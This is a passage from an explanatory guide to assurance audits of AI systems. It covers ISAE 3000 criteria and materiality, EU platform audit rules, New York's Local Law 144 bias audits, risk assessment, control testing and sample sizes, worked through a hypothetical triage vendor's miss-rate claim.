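A misstatement is a departure from criteria, so an auditor without suitable criteria cannot say whether a claim is wrong. ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria to have five qualities. The table applies these qualities to three claims an AI company might make.

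| Quality | "Our model is safe" | "Accuracy is 94% on benchmark X" | "Selection rates by group are as tabulated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the result helps users decide | Weak, since users can't tell which harms it covers | Weak if X differs from the users' own cases | Good for an employer worried about discrimination |
| Completeness: no omission that could affect users' decisions | Fails, with no list of hazards | Fails if some errors matter more than others | Depends on which groups the table includes |
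| Reliability: different auditors would get reasonably consistent results | Fails | Good if the rules fix the settings and scoring | Good once "selected" has a definition |
| Neutrality: the result is free from bias | Fails, since the company decides what "safe" means | Doubtful if the company chose X after seeing its scores | Doubtful if the company chose a flattering outcome to count |
| Understandability: users can understand the result | Fails, since each reader has a different idea of safety | Fair, but some will read it as accuracy in real use | Good, but some will read equal rates as proof of fairness |

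A company could make the safety claim auditable by listing hazards, a test for each and the highest failure rate it will accept. The auditor would then report against that list, and readers would have to judge for themselves whether it amounts to safety. There is no obvious list to borrow, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that many existing ways of evaluating AI lack concrete standards to measure systems against. Their proposal includes a rubric of good practice for each stage of a system's life, which they tried on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They use "assurance" to mean continuing, constructive work with developers, which is not how ISAE 3000 uses the word. Such a rubric could still supply criteria for a claim about how a developer works, provided different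 auditors would score the same developer similarly.

The benchmark claim is much easier to check, but it may be of little use to a hospital. Suppose benchmark X consists of 1,000 patient records, 60 of them urgent. A program that labels every patient non-urgent would be 94% accurate but miss every urgent case. The same score might be adequate for researchers comparing models on a balanced set of records, because whether criteria are suitable depends on who will use the result and for what.

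The amount of work the auditor must do on the criteria depends partly on their source. The IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. It presumes the same of criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, if the criteria are relevant to users' needs. It does not presume that a benchmark from a journal article is suitable. Criteria that a company designs for a single engagement are unsuitable if they produce a misleading claim. Ideally, the intended users or the engaging party acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes.

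A claim can therefore match its criteria exactly and still warrant an adverse conclusion. This would be the case if the company calculated its benchmark score correctly, but the auditor found after accepting the engagement that the criteria biased the result in a material and pervasive way.

### The EU's broader definition

EU rules on platform audits define a misstatement as any omission, misrepresentation or error, intentional or not, in the declarations or data that a provider gives its auditor, or in the testing environment that the provider makes available (European Commission Regulation 2024/436, Article 2(7)).

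This definition is broader than the one in ISAE 3000 because it includes the evidence. A faulty log is a misstatement even if the claim it supports is correct, whereas under ISAE 3000 it would only be unreliable evidence.

The inclusion of the testing environment is particularly useful for AI systems. Such an environment is usually a copy of the system on which an auditor can run experiments without affecting real users. Suppose a platform lets its auditor test a recommender system using invented teenage accounts, but the copy runs an outdated version or lacks the component that inserts advertisements. Even if the auditor records the results accurately, they describe the wrong system. Obtaining the evidence directly does not help, because the error was present before the auditor started. It is a misstatement even if an engineer simply forgot to update the copy.

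The definition, as worded, is also narrower because it covers only what the provider gives the auditor. A false figure in a public report might fall outside it if the auditor received the correct data. Article 10(6) separately requires the auditor to assess whether information the provider has a duty to publish is free from material errors and omissions that might make it misleading.

Article 2(12) defines the materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, individually or together, would reasonably affect the audit's findings, conclusions and opinions. ISAE 3000 instead bases materiality on whether a misstatement would change the users' decisions. The Commission's definition is somewhat circular, because the auditor needs a threshold to decide whether a deviation should change its conclusion.

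The auditor chooses a materiality threshold for each obligation before starting its procedures. Under Article 10(2), the audit report must describe that threshold, in numbers or in words, and any later change to the methods. For a report on removed posts, an auditor might tolerate errors of up to 1% in the total (an illustrative figure) but not the omission of any category of illegal content. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the results.

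The criteria in these audits may not be neutral, because auditors base them on the benchmarks that the provider uses to monitor its own compliance. If the provider meets those benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion is "positive with comments". Such comments are not supposed to concern compliance itself, so an auditor who thinks a benchmark is too lax to satisfy the law should not just add a comment. The auditor then has to decide when a weak benchmark becomes a breach, with the provider's own benchmark as the starting point.

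### Materiality when money is no guide

In a financial audit, the auditor often starts from a percentage of profit or revenue to set materiality. A miss rate has no equivalent benchmark, so the auditor must work from what users need to know. ISAE 3000 lets the auditor assume that users know the subject reasonably well, study the claim with reasonable diligence and understand the uncertainty in the measurement. Some hospital purchasing departments fit these assumptions better than others.

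Besides size, the IAASB lists qualitative factors, including how many people the subject affects, how the claim is worded, whether the misstatement was intentional, whether it affects compliance with the law and whether a result departs from a stated threshold. It offers no formula for combining them. In one of its examples, a hospital emergency department meets three value-for-money criteria and narrowly misses a fourth, and the auditor has to judge the department as a whole. The triage vendor's claim raises four such problems. The figures in them are illustrative.

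Suppose the model saw 10,000 urgent cases last year. Of the 9,600 adults, it missed 144, or 1.5%. Of the 400 children, it missed 56, or 14%. It missed 200 cases in total, exactly 2%, so the claim that it missed no more than 2% is true. If the criteria require separate rates by age, the claim is still misstated because the vendor left them out. Otherwise, the criteria themselves are incomplete, because the children's rate could well affect a hospital's decision. Auditors do not ordinarily consider the needs of particular users, such as children's hospitals, unless the engagement is designed for them. But most emergency departments treat children, so the hospitals seem to share a need for this rate.

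A rare, severe failure can have almost no effect on an overall failure rate. Suppose a software fault makes the model rank every arrival as non-urgent for 40 minutes one night, and a patient dies. If the vendor leaves that case out of its count, the miss rate falls from 1.91% to 1.90%. The omission is negligible in size, and materiality applies only to the information that the auditor's report covers. If the auditor discovered that the vendor had removed the case on purpose, they would have more reason to treat the omission as material, because intent is a qualitative factor. A better remedy is a criterion that requires the vendor to list every failure above a certain severity. Omitting one death would then be a serious misstatement regardless of its effect on the miss rate.

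After a model update, a claim can be true of the past year but false of the current version. Suppose the model missed 1.7% of urgent cases from January to November, and the vendor released a new version on 1 December that misses 5%. If every month had the same number of urgent cases, the rate for the year is 1.975%, so "missed no more than 2% last year" is accurate. But "misses no more than 2%" is inaccurate, because a hospital that buys the model in January gets the version that misses 5%. The auditor must consider relevant events up to the date of its report, and it can describe changes that make one period hard to compare with another. A conclusion on the annual figure that didn't mention the December release would be correct but quite misleading. The EU rules for platform audits address a similar problem by requiring the auditor to document non-compliance that lasted for only part of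 the audited period.

Small misstatements can also add up to a material one. Suppose the vendor reports 170 misses among 10,000 urgent cases, or 1.7%. The auditor finds that the vendor wrongly excluded 25 misses because staff had confirmed the model's ranking, 20 because one hospital sent its records late, and 15 because of duplicate patient numbers. Correcting any one of these errors would leave the rate below 2%, but correcting all three brings it to 2.3%. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the auditor to keep a running record of uncorrected misstatements and to judge them both individually and together. It suggests planning the tests around an amount smaller than materiality, since an auditor who looked only for errors of 30 misses or more would have found none of these.

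The auditor may ignore misstatements that are "clearly trivial". The IAASB reserves this term for matters of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than material ones, and inconsequential by size, nature and circumstances, so a misstatement can be immaterial without being clearly trivial. A single miscounted patient might qualify on size, but the error would not be clearly trivial if that patient was the only one who died.

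The auditor has to judge whether 2.3% is materially different from "no more than 2%". Some hospitals would buy the model at either rate, but the vendor chose the threshold and the true figure exceeds it. If the auditor considers the difference material and the vendor will not correct the claim, the auditor can give a qualified conclusion, which states that the claim is fairly stated "except for" the problem. If the effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse conclusion, which rejects the claim as a whole. When the entire claim is one number, an error in that number leaves little else that the auditor could call fairly stated.

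### Turning Local Law 144 into audit criteria

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how many decisions lie behind a simple table of results. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the final rule took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and a summary of the latest results is public. The audit must at least measure disparate impact (differences in outcomes between groups) by race or ethnicity, by sex, and by combinations of the two.

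Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose audit results but does not require the tool to pass. An employer can publish an accurate table showing that its tool selects women at half the rate of men and still comply, although other laws against discrimination continue to apply. A harmful tool can therefore satisfy the law if the auditor measures it properly and the results are published, which makes the compliance question close to the question of whether a claim is accurate.

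Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) set out detailed criteria for these audits in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They all work for BABL AI, the audit firm for which Brown also writes, and they acknowledge a business interest in the spread of such audits. The firm has used the framework for audits under the law since 2022.

Lam and colleagues call their method a criterion audit. An independent auditor checks a system against public, verifiable criteria that together amount to compliance with a law or standard. The auditee analyses its own tool and submits the evidence. The auditor then verifies that evidence, for instance by watching the auditee rerun a calculation, and publishes a finding on each criterion and an overall outcome. This resembles an attestation engagement. Lam and colleagues prefer it partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not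 be able to judge their own work impartially, but they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

Their criteria fall under three headings, but the law explicitly requires only disparate impact analysis. This analysis uses the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. These illustrative figures are for a tool that screened 1,000 applicants.

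| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 240 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 124 | 31% | 31 / 40 = 0.775 |

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the calculation uses each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample.

Under these criteria, a tool with a ratio below 0.8 does not fail, but the auditee has to justify why the group is at a disadvantage. It also has to report the uncertainty in the ratios and, where it uses selection rates, test whether the differences are statistically significant. The women's ratio of 0.775 would therefore need a justification, which gives the auditee a reason to look for a calculation that raises it. Suppose the auditee leaves out 25 rejected women because their applications were incomplete, but keeps the men with incomplete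 applications. The women's selection rate becomes 124 out of 375, or 33.1%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.83. An error affecting 2.5% of the applicants has moved the ratio above 0.8, so it is probably material, even though the law attaches no penalty to a low ratio.

Totals by race or gender alone can hide differences between combined groups. Suppose there are two racial groups, A and B, with 100 men and 100 women in each. The tool selects 50% of the men in A and the women in B, but only 30% of the women in A and the men in B. The selection rate is 40% for men, for women, for A and for B, so every impact ratio based on race or gender alone is 1.00. But the ratio for women in A is 0.6 (30% divided by 50%). The criteria require figures for every combination of race or ethnicity and gender, and the number of applicants whose group is unknown.

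Auditees may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the sample, but they must justify this and report each group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In a sample of 1,000, such a group has fewer than 20 people, too few for a stable ratio. In a sample of a million, it could have 19,000 people, and small sample size would be hard to accept as a justification.

Much of the auditor's work is checking choices the auditee made before any of these calculations. A "positive outcome" might be an interview or a job offer, and the two can give different impact ratios. The auditee must explain its choice, along with any score threshold it uses. It must list the settings that customers can change, say which of them affect outcomes, and disclose the settings it used for the analysis. It must also explain why its dataset is appropriate and how it collected people's race and gender. If it inferred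 race or gender, it must carry the resulting errors through to the impact ratios.

Lam and colleagues added the other headings, governance and risk assessment, because they think an auditor cannot judge how rigorous the numbers are without knowing how the company produced them. For governance, the company must have a person or committee accountable for the risk of disparate impact. That person or committee must have defined duties, influence over product changes, and evidence of having done the work before the audit began. For risk assessment, the company must have looked within the past year for sources of bias throughout the tool's life, and considered how likely and severe the harm to different people would be.

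The risk assessment can change which metrics the auditor accepts. In one example, a company notes that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. A selection rate that counts everyone on the list would then miss bias in who appears on the first page, so the auditor should question that metric.

These criteria are much more precise than "our tool is fair", but their reliability is uneven. They leave auditors almost no discretion over which statistical test to use, specifying one for samples of 30 or more and another for smaller samples. Other criteria require a justification to be "appropriate" or a risk evaluation to be "sufficiently rigorous", and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether these are met. Lam and colleagues rely on training to narrow such differences, but report that aspiring algorithm auditors have few training resources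 and learn largely on the job.

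## Assessing inherent risk and control risk in an AI system

Once the auditor knows what an accurate claim would look like, they can estimate how likely the actual claim is to be materially wrong. The most detailed guidance is in ISA 315, the international standard on risk assessment in financial audits. Singapore's edition, ISCA's *Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2021), has the auditor learn how the organisation works, identify where its statements could be wrong, rate the inherent risk of each possible error and then assess control risk. ISAE 3000 is less detailed, but the triage vendor's auditor could follow the same order.

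Assessing inherent risk before control risk matters because good controls can make a claim look less error-prone than it is. An auditor who hears about the vendor's second team of label checkers before asking how often nurses disagree may underrate the disagreement. The auditor also must not design early work to favour evidence that confirms what the auditee has said.

### Understanding the system and its use

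Auditors learn about an organisation by questioning its staff, comparing its figures with what they would expect, and observing or inspecting its work. ISCA suggests asking people in different jobs. At the triage vendor, the data team can explain how it counts misses, engineers know about outages, and sales staff know what they promised the hospitals. Suppose the data team says the model works the same way everywhere, but a salesperson mentions that six hospitals turn off its alerts at night. The auditor then has to find out how the vendor counts patients who arrive at night.

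The auditor must also decide where the system ends. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together. It distinguishes connections between components of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between two AI systems. In its hospital examples, a data link could introduce formatting errors into patient records on their way to a diagnostic model. Doctors could use a system's recommendations in unexpected ways when they triage patients. A commercial language model could write summaries that feed into another model's risk predictions. Any of these could affect how many urgent patients a hospital misses, even if nobody had changed the triage model.

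### Finding where the claim could go wrong

In a financial audit, the auditor breaks a figure down into assertions, for example that every recorded sale took place and that the company recorded every sale. The triage claim similarly rests on the assertions that the vendor counted every urgent case from every hospital, that all the cases date from last year, that each patient has the right label, that the log shows the ranking the nurse saw, and that the arithmetic is correct.

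The arithmetic is easy to check, but completeness is much harder because missed cases are the most likely to be absent from the records. For example, a patient whom the model ranks as non-urgent may go home, collapse and be treated at a different hospital, and the vendor may never learn that the case was urgent. Such gaps make the reported miss rate too low.

If the vendor's risk assessment missed this problem, ISCA requires the auditor to consider whether the vendor should have found it and, if so, why it did not. A vendor that did not consider patients treated elsewhere may have missed other problems too.

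### Rating inherent risk

The auditor rates each risk by how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. Under ISA 315, the result falls on a spectrum, and a risk near the top is "significant". For a significant risk, the auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that they exist, even if it does not plan to rely on them. ICAEW, an English accountancy body, lists five factors that the IAASB introduced in its 2019 revision of the standard to help with the rating: complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty, and susceptibility to misstatement through management bias or fraud. The figures in the following examples are illustrative.

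Complexity comes from the information itself or from the way the company prepares it. The triage vendor might combine records from 30 hospitals that use four record systems. If one system gives patients a new number when they change wards, the vendor could match a ranking to the wrong patient's outcome.

Subjectivity is a problem when reasonable people could measure the same thing differently, as with disputed labels. Suppose two nurses review every patient. They agree that 8,000 patients are urgent and disagree about another 2,000. The model missed 120 of the 8,000 patients both nurses considered urgent, or 1.5%, and 300 of the 10,000 that at least one nurse considered urgent, or 3%. If the criteria don't specify which patients count as urgent, the vendor can report the lower rate.

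A counting method that used to work can fail when the model or its users change. If a model update reverses the urgency scale, the vendor's old counting script will treat the most urgent patients as the least urgent. A change in users can be harder to notice. An annual rate estimated from a sample of spring records may be wrong if several hospitals with much older patients join in the autumn.

Uncertainty arises when nobody can observe the answer directly. Suppose hospitals sent home 90,000 patients whom the model had ranked as non-urgent. The vendor followed up a random 3,000 of them, found 6 urgent cases, and scaled this up to 180 misses. If the model also caught 9,820 urgent cases, the estimated miss rate is 1.8%. Because this estimate is based on only 6 observed misses, its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.7% to 3.8%.

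Susceptibility to bias or fraud depends on incentive and opportunity. Suppose the vendor's miss rate in December is 2.1%, or 210 misses among 10,000 urgent cases. Its staff recheck the labels of the 210 misses, but not of the cases the model caught, and decide that 15 were not urgent. The rate falls to 195 out of 9,985, or 1.95%. Even if the staff made every correction honestly, rechecking only the misses could lower the rate but not raise it.

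The factors often occur together, and ISCA notes that more subjective judgements can leave more room for bias. They help the auditor decide where to focus, although they don't produce a number like the 0.8 in the triage example. In this case, disputed labels and patients lost to follow-up deserve far more attention than the arithmetic.

### Deciding which controls to rely on

Some controls address a possible misstatement directly. At the triage vendor, the second team's rechecks can correct a wrong label before it affects the miss rate. The approval of model changes supports the accuracy of the reported miss rate less directly. Its main purpose is to keep bad versions away from patients, but it can also stop an update that would break the log, and it leaves a record of which version ran when.

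Under ISCA's rule, if an auditor does not plan to test whether controls work, it must assess the risk of material misstatement as equal to inherent risk. The auditor could not give the triage vendor a control risk of 0.5 just because the second team exists and seems competent. Without tests of the rechecks, the risk of material misstatement would stay at 0.8, and the permitted detection risk would be half what a control risk of 0.5 would allow.

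An auditor may decide that testing a control takes more work than it saves, for instance if the auditor can easily recount the misses from hospital records. But if the vendor's log is the only record of the rankings that nurses saw, the auditor cannot tell from a recount whether somebody altered the log. The auditor then has to test who can edit the log and whether it captures every ranking.

Even a well-designed control can fail. In one of ISCA's examples, the person responsible for reviewing a report of exceptions does not understand its purpose. Staff can also collude, and managers can override controls.

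### The German standard for AI audits

ISA 315 does not list the controls an AI system should have. IDW PS 861, a standard from the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), the German institute of public auditors, comes closer. Betriebs-Berater (2022), a German trade journal, reported the IDW's consultation on a draft, and Betriebs-Berater (2023) announced the final version, dated March 2023, that April. In May 2026, Germany's chamber of auditors, WPK (2026), listed the March 2023 version as the current standard for voluntary audits of AI systems outside the financial audit. The chamber also listed the IDW's questions and answers of June 2025 on using the standard to audit compliance with the EU's AI Act.

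Reports under IDW PS 861 build on ISAE 3000, according to *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024) by Rödl & Partner, an audit and advisory firm that sells such audits. The firm lists the criteria as ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor works from management's description of the AI system. Jakoby's 2022 article on the draft standard, *Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems*, advises auditors to pay particular attention to whether that description is complete and up to date. If the triage vendor's description left out a language model that summarises nurses' notes, an auditor who relied only on the description would never test that model.

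Jakoby also reports that the draft defined AI narrowly, excluding classical statistical methods and conventionally programmed routines. A triage score based on classical statistics could therefore have fallen outside the draft, even if hospitals used it the same way as a neural network.

IDW PS 861 divides an AI system into five parts. Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* (2025) describes what a company should have in place for each. The last column of the table gives an example of how an auditor might test this at the triage vendor.

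| Part | What the company should have | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, compliance and monitoring | An AI strategy, documented responsibilities, a process for correcting weaknesses, and signals that show when a human must intervene | Follow three hospital complaints from receipt to correction |
| Data | Rules on the source, suitability, documentation and monitoring of internal and external data | Trace a sample of training records back to the hospitals and compare the labels |
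| Algorithms and models | Traceable decisions, enough accuracy for the intended use, and testing and approval of manual changes during learning | Compare the changes to the model with the test results and approvals |
| Application | Change management, testing and approval that let only authorised versions go live, and monitoring of live operation | Compare the version running at each hospital with the approved version |
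| IT infrastructure | Access controls, protection against malware, physical security, and backup and recovery | Check who can edit the ranking log, and restore it from a backup |

Most of these requirements are about how the company works. Rödl & Partner suggests monitoring the live application with measures such as response time and system stability, but a triage model could be fast and stable while missing one urgent patient in ten. The auditor would need to find out whether the vendor also monitors how often the model misses urgent patients.

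### Approval of model changes, from design to operation

As an example of testing a control, suppose the triage vendor requires someone outside the development team to review each new version's test results and sign an approval before the version goes live. Suppose also that the vendor released 40 versions last year.

The auditor first asks whether the control, as designed, would work if everyone followed it. The control needs to define what counts as a new version. If it covers retraining but not a change to the alarm threshold, an engineer could double the number of misses without approval. The approver should be independent of the developers, and the tests should cover children and the ranking log as well as overall accuracy. The auditor also asks what happens when an urgent repair has to go out at night.

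Next, the auditor establishes that the vendor has implemented the control. ISCA requires more than asking staff. The auditor could take the June release, read its test results, find the signed approval and confirm that the version running at a hospital matches the approved file. The auditor could also watch an engineer try to release an unapproved version in a test environment and see whether the software blocks it. These checks would show that the control existed and worked on one occasion.

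To test whether the control operated all year, the auditor needs a complete list of releases from the deployment system. The file of approvals would not include a release that skipped the process. Suppose 4 of the 40 releases went live without approval. An auditor who checked 10 releases at random would have about a 30% chance of finding none of the 4. With only 40 releases, it would be better to check them all.

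An approver's signature on a release doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the test results. If the approver signed 12 releases in one afternoon and opened the test results for only 3, the control did little to stop a bad release, even though all 12 were signed. The auditor could ask the approver to explain one of the decisions, or look for releases that the approver rejected. A year without rejections might mean that the developers are careful or that the approver signs everything without checking.

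If the auditor finds the 4 unapproved releases, it can't rely on the control for those releases and should find out whether any of them changed the log or the way the vendor counts misses. The vendor's miss rate may still be right. The auditor should also check whether the control changed during the year. If the vendor moved to a new deployment system in October, tests of releases from January to September are weak evidence about the last three months.

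### Type 1 and type 2 reports

Customers of a service company rarely test its controls themselves, and often rely on a report from the company's auditor. ISAE 3402 reports come in two types. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives a conclusion on whether the company has fairly described its system and suitably designed its controls on a particular date. A type 2 report covers a period, usually of at least six months. In it, the auditor also gives a conclusion on whether the controls operated effectively during that period, and describes the tests and their results.

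For the triage vendor, a type 1 report as at 31 December could be clean even if four versions had gone live without approval in the summer. An auditor preparing a type 2 report for the whole year would have to test the approvals and report any exceptions. The auditor might still give a clean opinion if other controls had made up for the exceptions, so a hospital should read the test results as well as the opinion. The hospital should also check the dates, because a type 2 report whose period ends in September doesn't cover a deployment system introduced in October or a model introduced in December.

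ISAE 3402 would not normally apply to the triage vendor, because it covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting. But auditors make the same distinction under other standards. Rödl & Partner's *IT Audit, IT Assurance & AI* advertises type I and type II audits of cloud security under ISAE 3000. The firm's *IDW PS 860* describes a related German standard for IT audits, which separates the appropriateness of controls (their design and implementation) from their effectiveness over time.

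These reports can also assume that customers have controls of their own. For example, the vendor's controls might be adequate only if each hospital restricts who can change its alarm threshold. Under ISAE 3402, the vendor's description must identify the customer controls needed to achieve its stated objectives, but the vendor's auditor does not test whether customers have them.

### Models from outside suppliers

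Suppose the triage vendor uses another company's language model to turn nurses' notes into data for its own model. The supplier updates the language model, which then starts leaving out some mentions of chest pain. The vendor's approval control does not catch this, because the vendor has not released anything. An auditor could test every approval for the year, find no exceptions, and still not know that the system had changed.

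Davis and colleagues found that companies building on someone else's model often cannot see how the supplier manages it, and have to assess the risks indirectly through their own deployments. They cite an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where reliance on outside partners for training data and models limited what the company and its auditors could examine. They also mention Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning, disrupting more than 60 accounts.

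ISAE 3402 gives auditors two ways to deal with a supplier. Under the inclusive method, the vendor's description covers the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them along with the vendor's. In the example, the auditor would examine how the supplier approves updates and tells customers about them. This requires the supplier's cooperation, which a small vendor may not get from a large AI company. The inclusive method can still leave out the supplier's own suppliers and the hospitals' controls, and it covers only the controls described as relevant.

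Under the carve-out method, the vendor describes what the supplier does but excludes the supplier's controls, so the auditor does not examine how the supplier trains, updates or secures its model. The vendor's own controls for monitoring the supplier remain in scope. One such control might be reading the supplier's type 2 report, but that report is of little use if it covers only data security or if its period ended before the update. The supplier's report may also carve out the company that hosts its model. A hospital could then receive two clean reports, neither of which covers the hosting company's controls.

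A vendor can reduce the problem by fixing the model version in its contract, requiring notice of changes, or running the same test cases every day. The auditor can test all of these controls. For daily tests, it should ask what size of change they would detect. If the outputs are normally stable, rerunning 50 urgent cases might quickly reveal that the supplier had changed something. It would be much less useful for showing whether the new version was worse, because an increase in the miss rate from 2% to 5% would add only 1.5 misses on average. (These figures are illustrative.)

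### Controls and the behaviour of opaque models

Even with full access to a supplier, an auditor may not be able to explain why a large model gives a particular answer. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the Dutch IT audit magazine Compact, argues that auditors can already assess such systems with methods adapted from IT audits. It notes that the harmonised standard for assessing AI systems under the EU's AI Act is still missing, and that ISO/IEC 42006 covers only audits of management systems. An auditor can still define the scope, analyse the risks, plan and carry out the tests, and report, as in any other IT audit.

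Compact divides the tests into qualitative ones, which examine the controls around a system, and quantitative ones, which examine its behaviour directly. Neither kind requires a full explanation of how the model works. In Compact's example, an invented lender uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. To assess fairness, the auditor checks whether the lender has put formal fairness policies into practice, then compares approval rates for different groups.

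The main objection to relying on controls is that a company can follow a good process and still produce a bad model, as Brown argued about governance documents. The lender could have guidelines for inclusive training data and a careful record of its attempts to reduce bias, but still approve 60% of men and 45% of equally creditworthy women (illustrative figures). It would pass the policy check but do badly in the comparison of approval rates. Compact pairs the two kinds of test for each criterion, so the objection applies mainly to auditors who only check policies.

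Tests of controls are still useful in such a pair because direct tests cover only particular versions and inputs. If an auditor tests the triage model in October, only the vendor's change controls connect that result to the version running in November. The auditor can use strong change controls to judge how long a good result remains relevant, but not to offset a poor one.

Some of the advice in Compact is less convincing. It tells auditors to sort the procedures in their reports by level of assurance, with substantive tests counting towards reasonable assurance and reviews of controls or documents towards limited assurance. Under ISAE 3000, however, the level of assurance applies to the whole engagement, and testing controls can contribute to reasonable assurance. For security, Compact suggests inspecting about 5 to 10 data-handling operations. If encryption failed in 10% of operations,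 a random sample of 10 would contain no failures about 35% of the time. Compact acknowledges that existing IT frameworks do not fully cover AI systems and expresses hope that future standards will clarify what counts as sufficient evidence. Its case is therefore strongest for narrow claims with clear criteria, where the auditor can work out how much evidence is needed.

Testing a model's behaviour may also leave out much of the system around it. Davis and colleagues cite a finding by Rismani and colleagues that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. Davis and colleagues started from 4,259 documents, nearly all found through database searches in November 2024, and kept 58 that treated the integration of systems as central to an AI audit. The proportion kept is not an estimate of how many audits examine whole systems, because the search results included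 duplicates and papers on other subjects. Of the 58 documents, 65.5% proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Technical performance was the most common thing to assess, at 69%, while only 10.3% assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible.

An audit that claims to cover a system may test only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a study that set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but used only model-level measures such as sensitivity, the share of actual cases a model detects. An auditor who did the same at the triage vendor could learn how well the model ranks the records it receives, but not whether those records are complete or whether nurses see the rankings in time.

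## Testing an AI system to lower detection risk

Once the auditor has assessed inherent risk and control risk, detection risk is the only part of audit risk it can still reduce. For the triage vendor, the audit risk formula allowed a detection risk of 0.125 if the vendor's controls worked and 0.0625 if they didn't. The auditor has to turn those numbers into a choice of tests and a number of patients. (All figures for the vendor remain illustrative.)

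### What each kind of test can show

The vendor's log should record how the model ranked each patient, when it did so and which version was running. The auditor can inspect the log to find gaps, such as a whole night with no rankings at a busy hospital. But the log does not show whether a patient was really urgent, and it may not show whether a nurse ever saw the ranking.

The auditor can also re-perform the vendor's work. If the auditor recounts the misses in the vendor's data and gets the same rate, the arithmetic is right, though the labels may still be wrong. In a more demanding test, the auditor feeds saved patient records into the saved model and compares the new rankings with those in the log. Differences could reveal a corrupted log or an undocumented change to the model. This works only if the vendor kept each record as it was when the model ranked it, along with the model version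 and its settings. The test is harder with a language model, which can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor would have to run each record several times and decide how much variation to expect.

In an independent test, the auditor chooses the cases and has its own nurses label them. Which cases it should choose depends on what it wants to learn. Deliberately difficult cases, such as heart attacks that look like indigestion, can expose faults quickly, but the model's error rate on them is not its miss rate in hospitals, which see a different mix of patients. A random selection of past patients gives an estimate of the miss rate but may contain no example of a rare and dangerous fault.

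An analytical comparison checks a reported figure against what the auditor would expect from other information. Suppose the vendor reports 170 misses for the year, while hospital records show that 260 patients whom the model ranked as non-urgent went into intensive care within a day. Some of those patients may have become worse after they arrived, so the two figures measure different things, but the gap of 90 still needs an explanation. Such comparisons take little work and can cover the whole year, but they don't establish the miss rate, and a figure that looks normal can be wrong.

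An auditor who observes the model in use can learn things that no record contains, such as that nurses silence its alerts during busy shifts. However, staff may behave differently while an auditor is watching. Misses are also too rare to count through observation. At a hospital with ten urgent cases a day, a model with a 2% miss rate would miss about one patient every five days.

The best way to test the 2% claim is probably to draw a random sample of patients from hospital records, get fresh labels from independent nurses, and check the log to see how the model ranked those patients. The auditor could then use analytical comparison and observation to look for problems the sample would not reveal.

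EU platform audits require only some of these procedures in every case. Under Article 10(5) of the European Commission's rules, the auditor must test and analyse the provider's internal controls for each obligation and use analytical procedures to assess compliance itself. The auditor must test compliance directly, including by testing algorithms, only where they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. According to a recital, however, audit methods for algorithmic systems should include tests, such as independently reproducing accuracy figures, running experiments in simulated environments, and scraping or adversarially testing the live system.

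### How many cases to test

Suppose the auditor draws urgent cases at random and will pass the claim only if the model missed none of them. If the true miss rate is 2%, the model gets each case right with probability 0.98, so the chance that *n* cases contain no miss is 0.98ⁿ. A model with a higher miss rate would be less likely to pass. The auditor therefore needs a sample large enough that

*0.98ⁿ ≤ detection risk*

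A detection risk of 0.125 requires testing 103 patient cases, and a detection risk of 0.0625 requires 138. If the vendor's controls turn out not to work, the auditor needs the lower detection risk and has to test 35 more cases.

Testing a stricter claim requires a much larger sample. If the vendor claimed a miss rate of at most 0.1%, a detection risk of 0.125 would take 2,079 cases to reach. At 15 minutes per case, nurses would spend about 520 hours labelling them, compared with 26 hours for 103 cases.

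Allowing no misses can also lead the auditor to reject a good model. If the true miss rate is 1%, the vendor's claim is correct, but a sample of 103 cases will contain at least one miss about 64% of the time. Audit risk doesn't include the risk of wrongly rejecting a correct claim, as Woodhead complained. That error would matter to the vendor and the hospitals, who could lose a useful model or pay for a second round of tests.

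A larger sample with some misses allowed reduces the problem. Each plan in the table keeps detection risk at or just below 0.125.

| Misses allowed | Urgent cases needed | Highest miss rate in the sample that passes | Chance of failing a model whose true miss rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 0% | 64% |
| 2 | 249 | 0.8% | 45% |
| 5 | 441 | 1.1% | 28% |
| 10 | 741 | 1.3% | 13% |

Chance has less effect on the larger samples, so it is easier to tell a model with a 1% miss rate from one with a 2% miss rate. The auditor has to decide whether this is worth testing seven times as many patients.

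Even in the largest sample, the highest miss rate that passes is well below 2%, to allow for chance. If an auditor passed any sample with a miss rate of 2% or less, two misses in 103 cases would be acceptable, and a model with a true rate of 2% would pass about 66% of the time. The stricter threshold also means that a model with a true rate of 1.9% would fail the 741-case test more than 80% of the time, even though the claim is correct. When the true rate is that close to 2%, counting every case would be better, if the records allow it.

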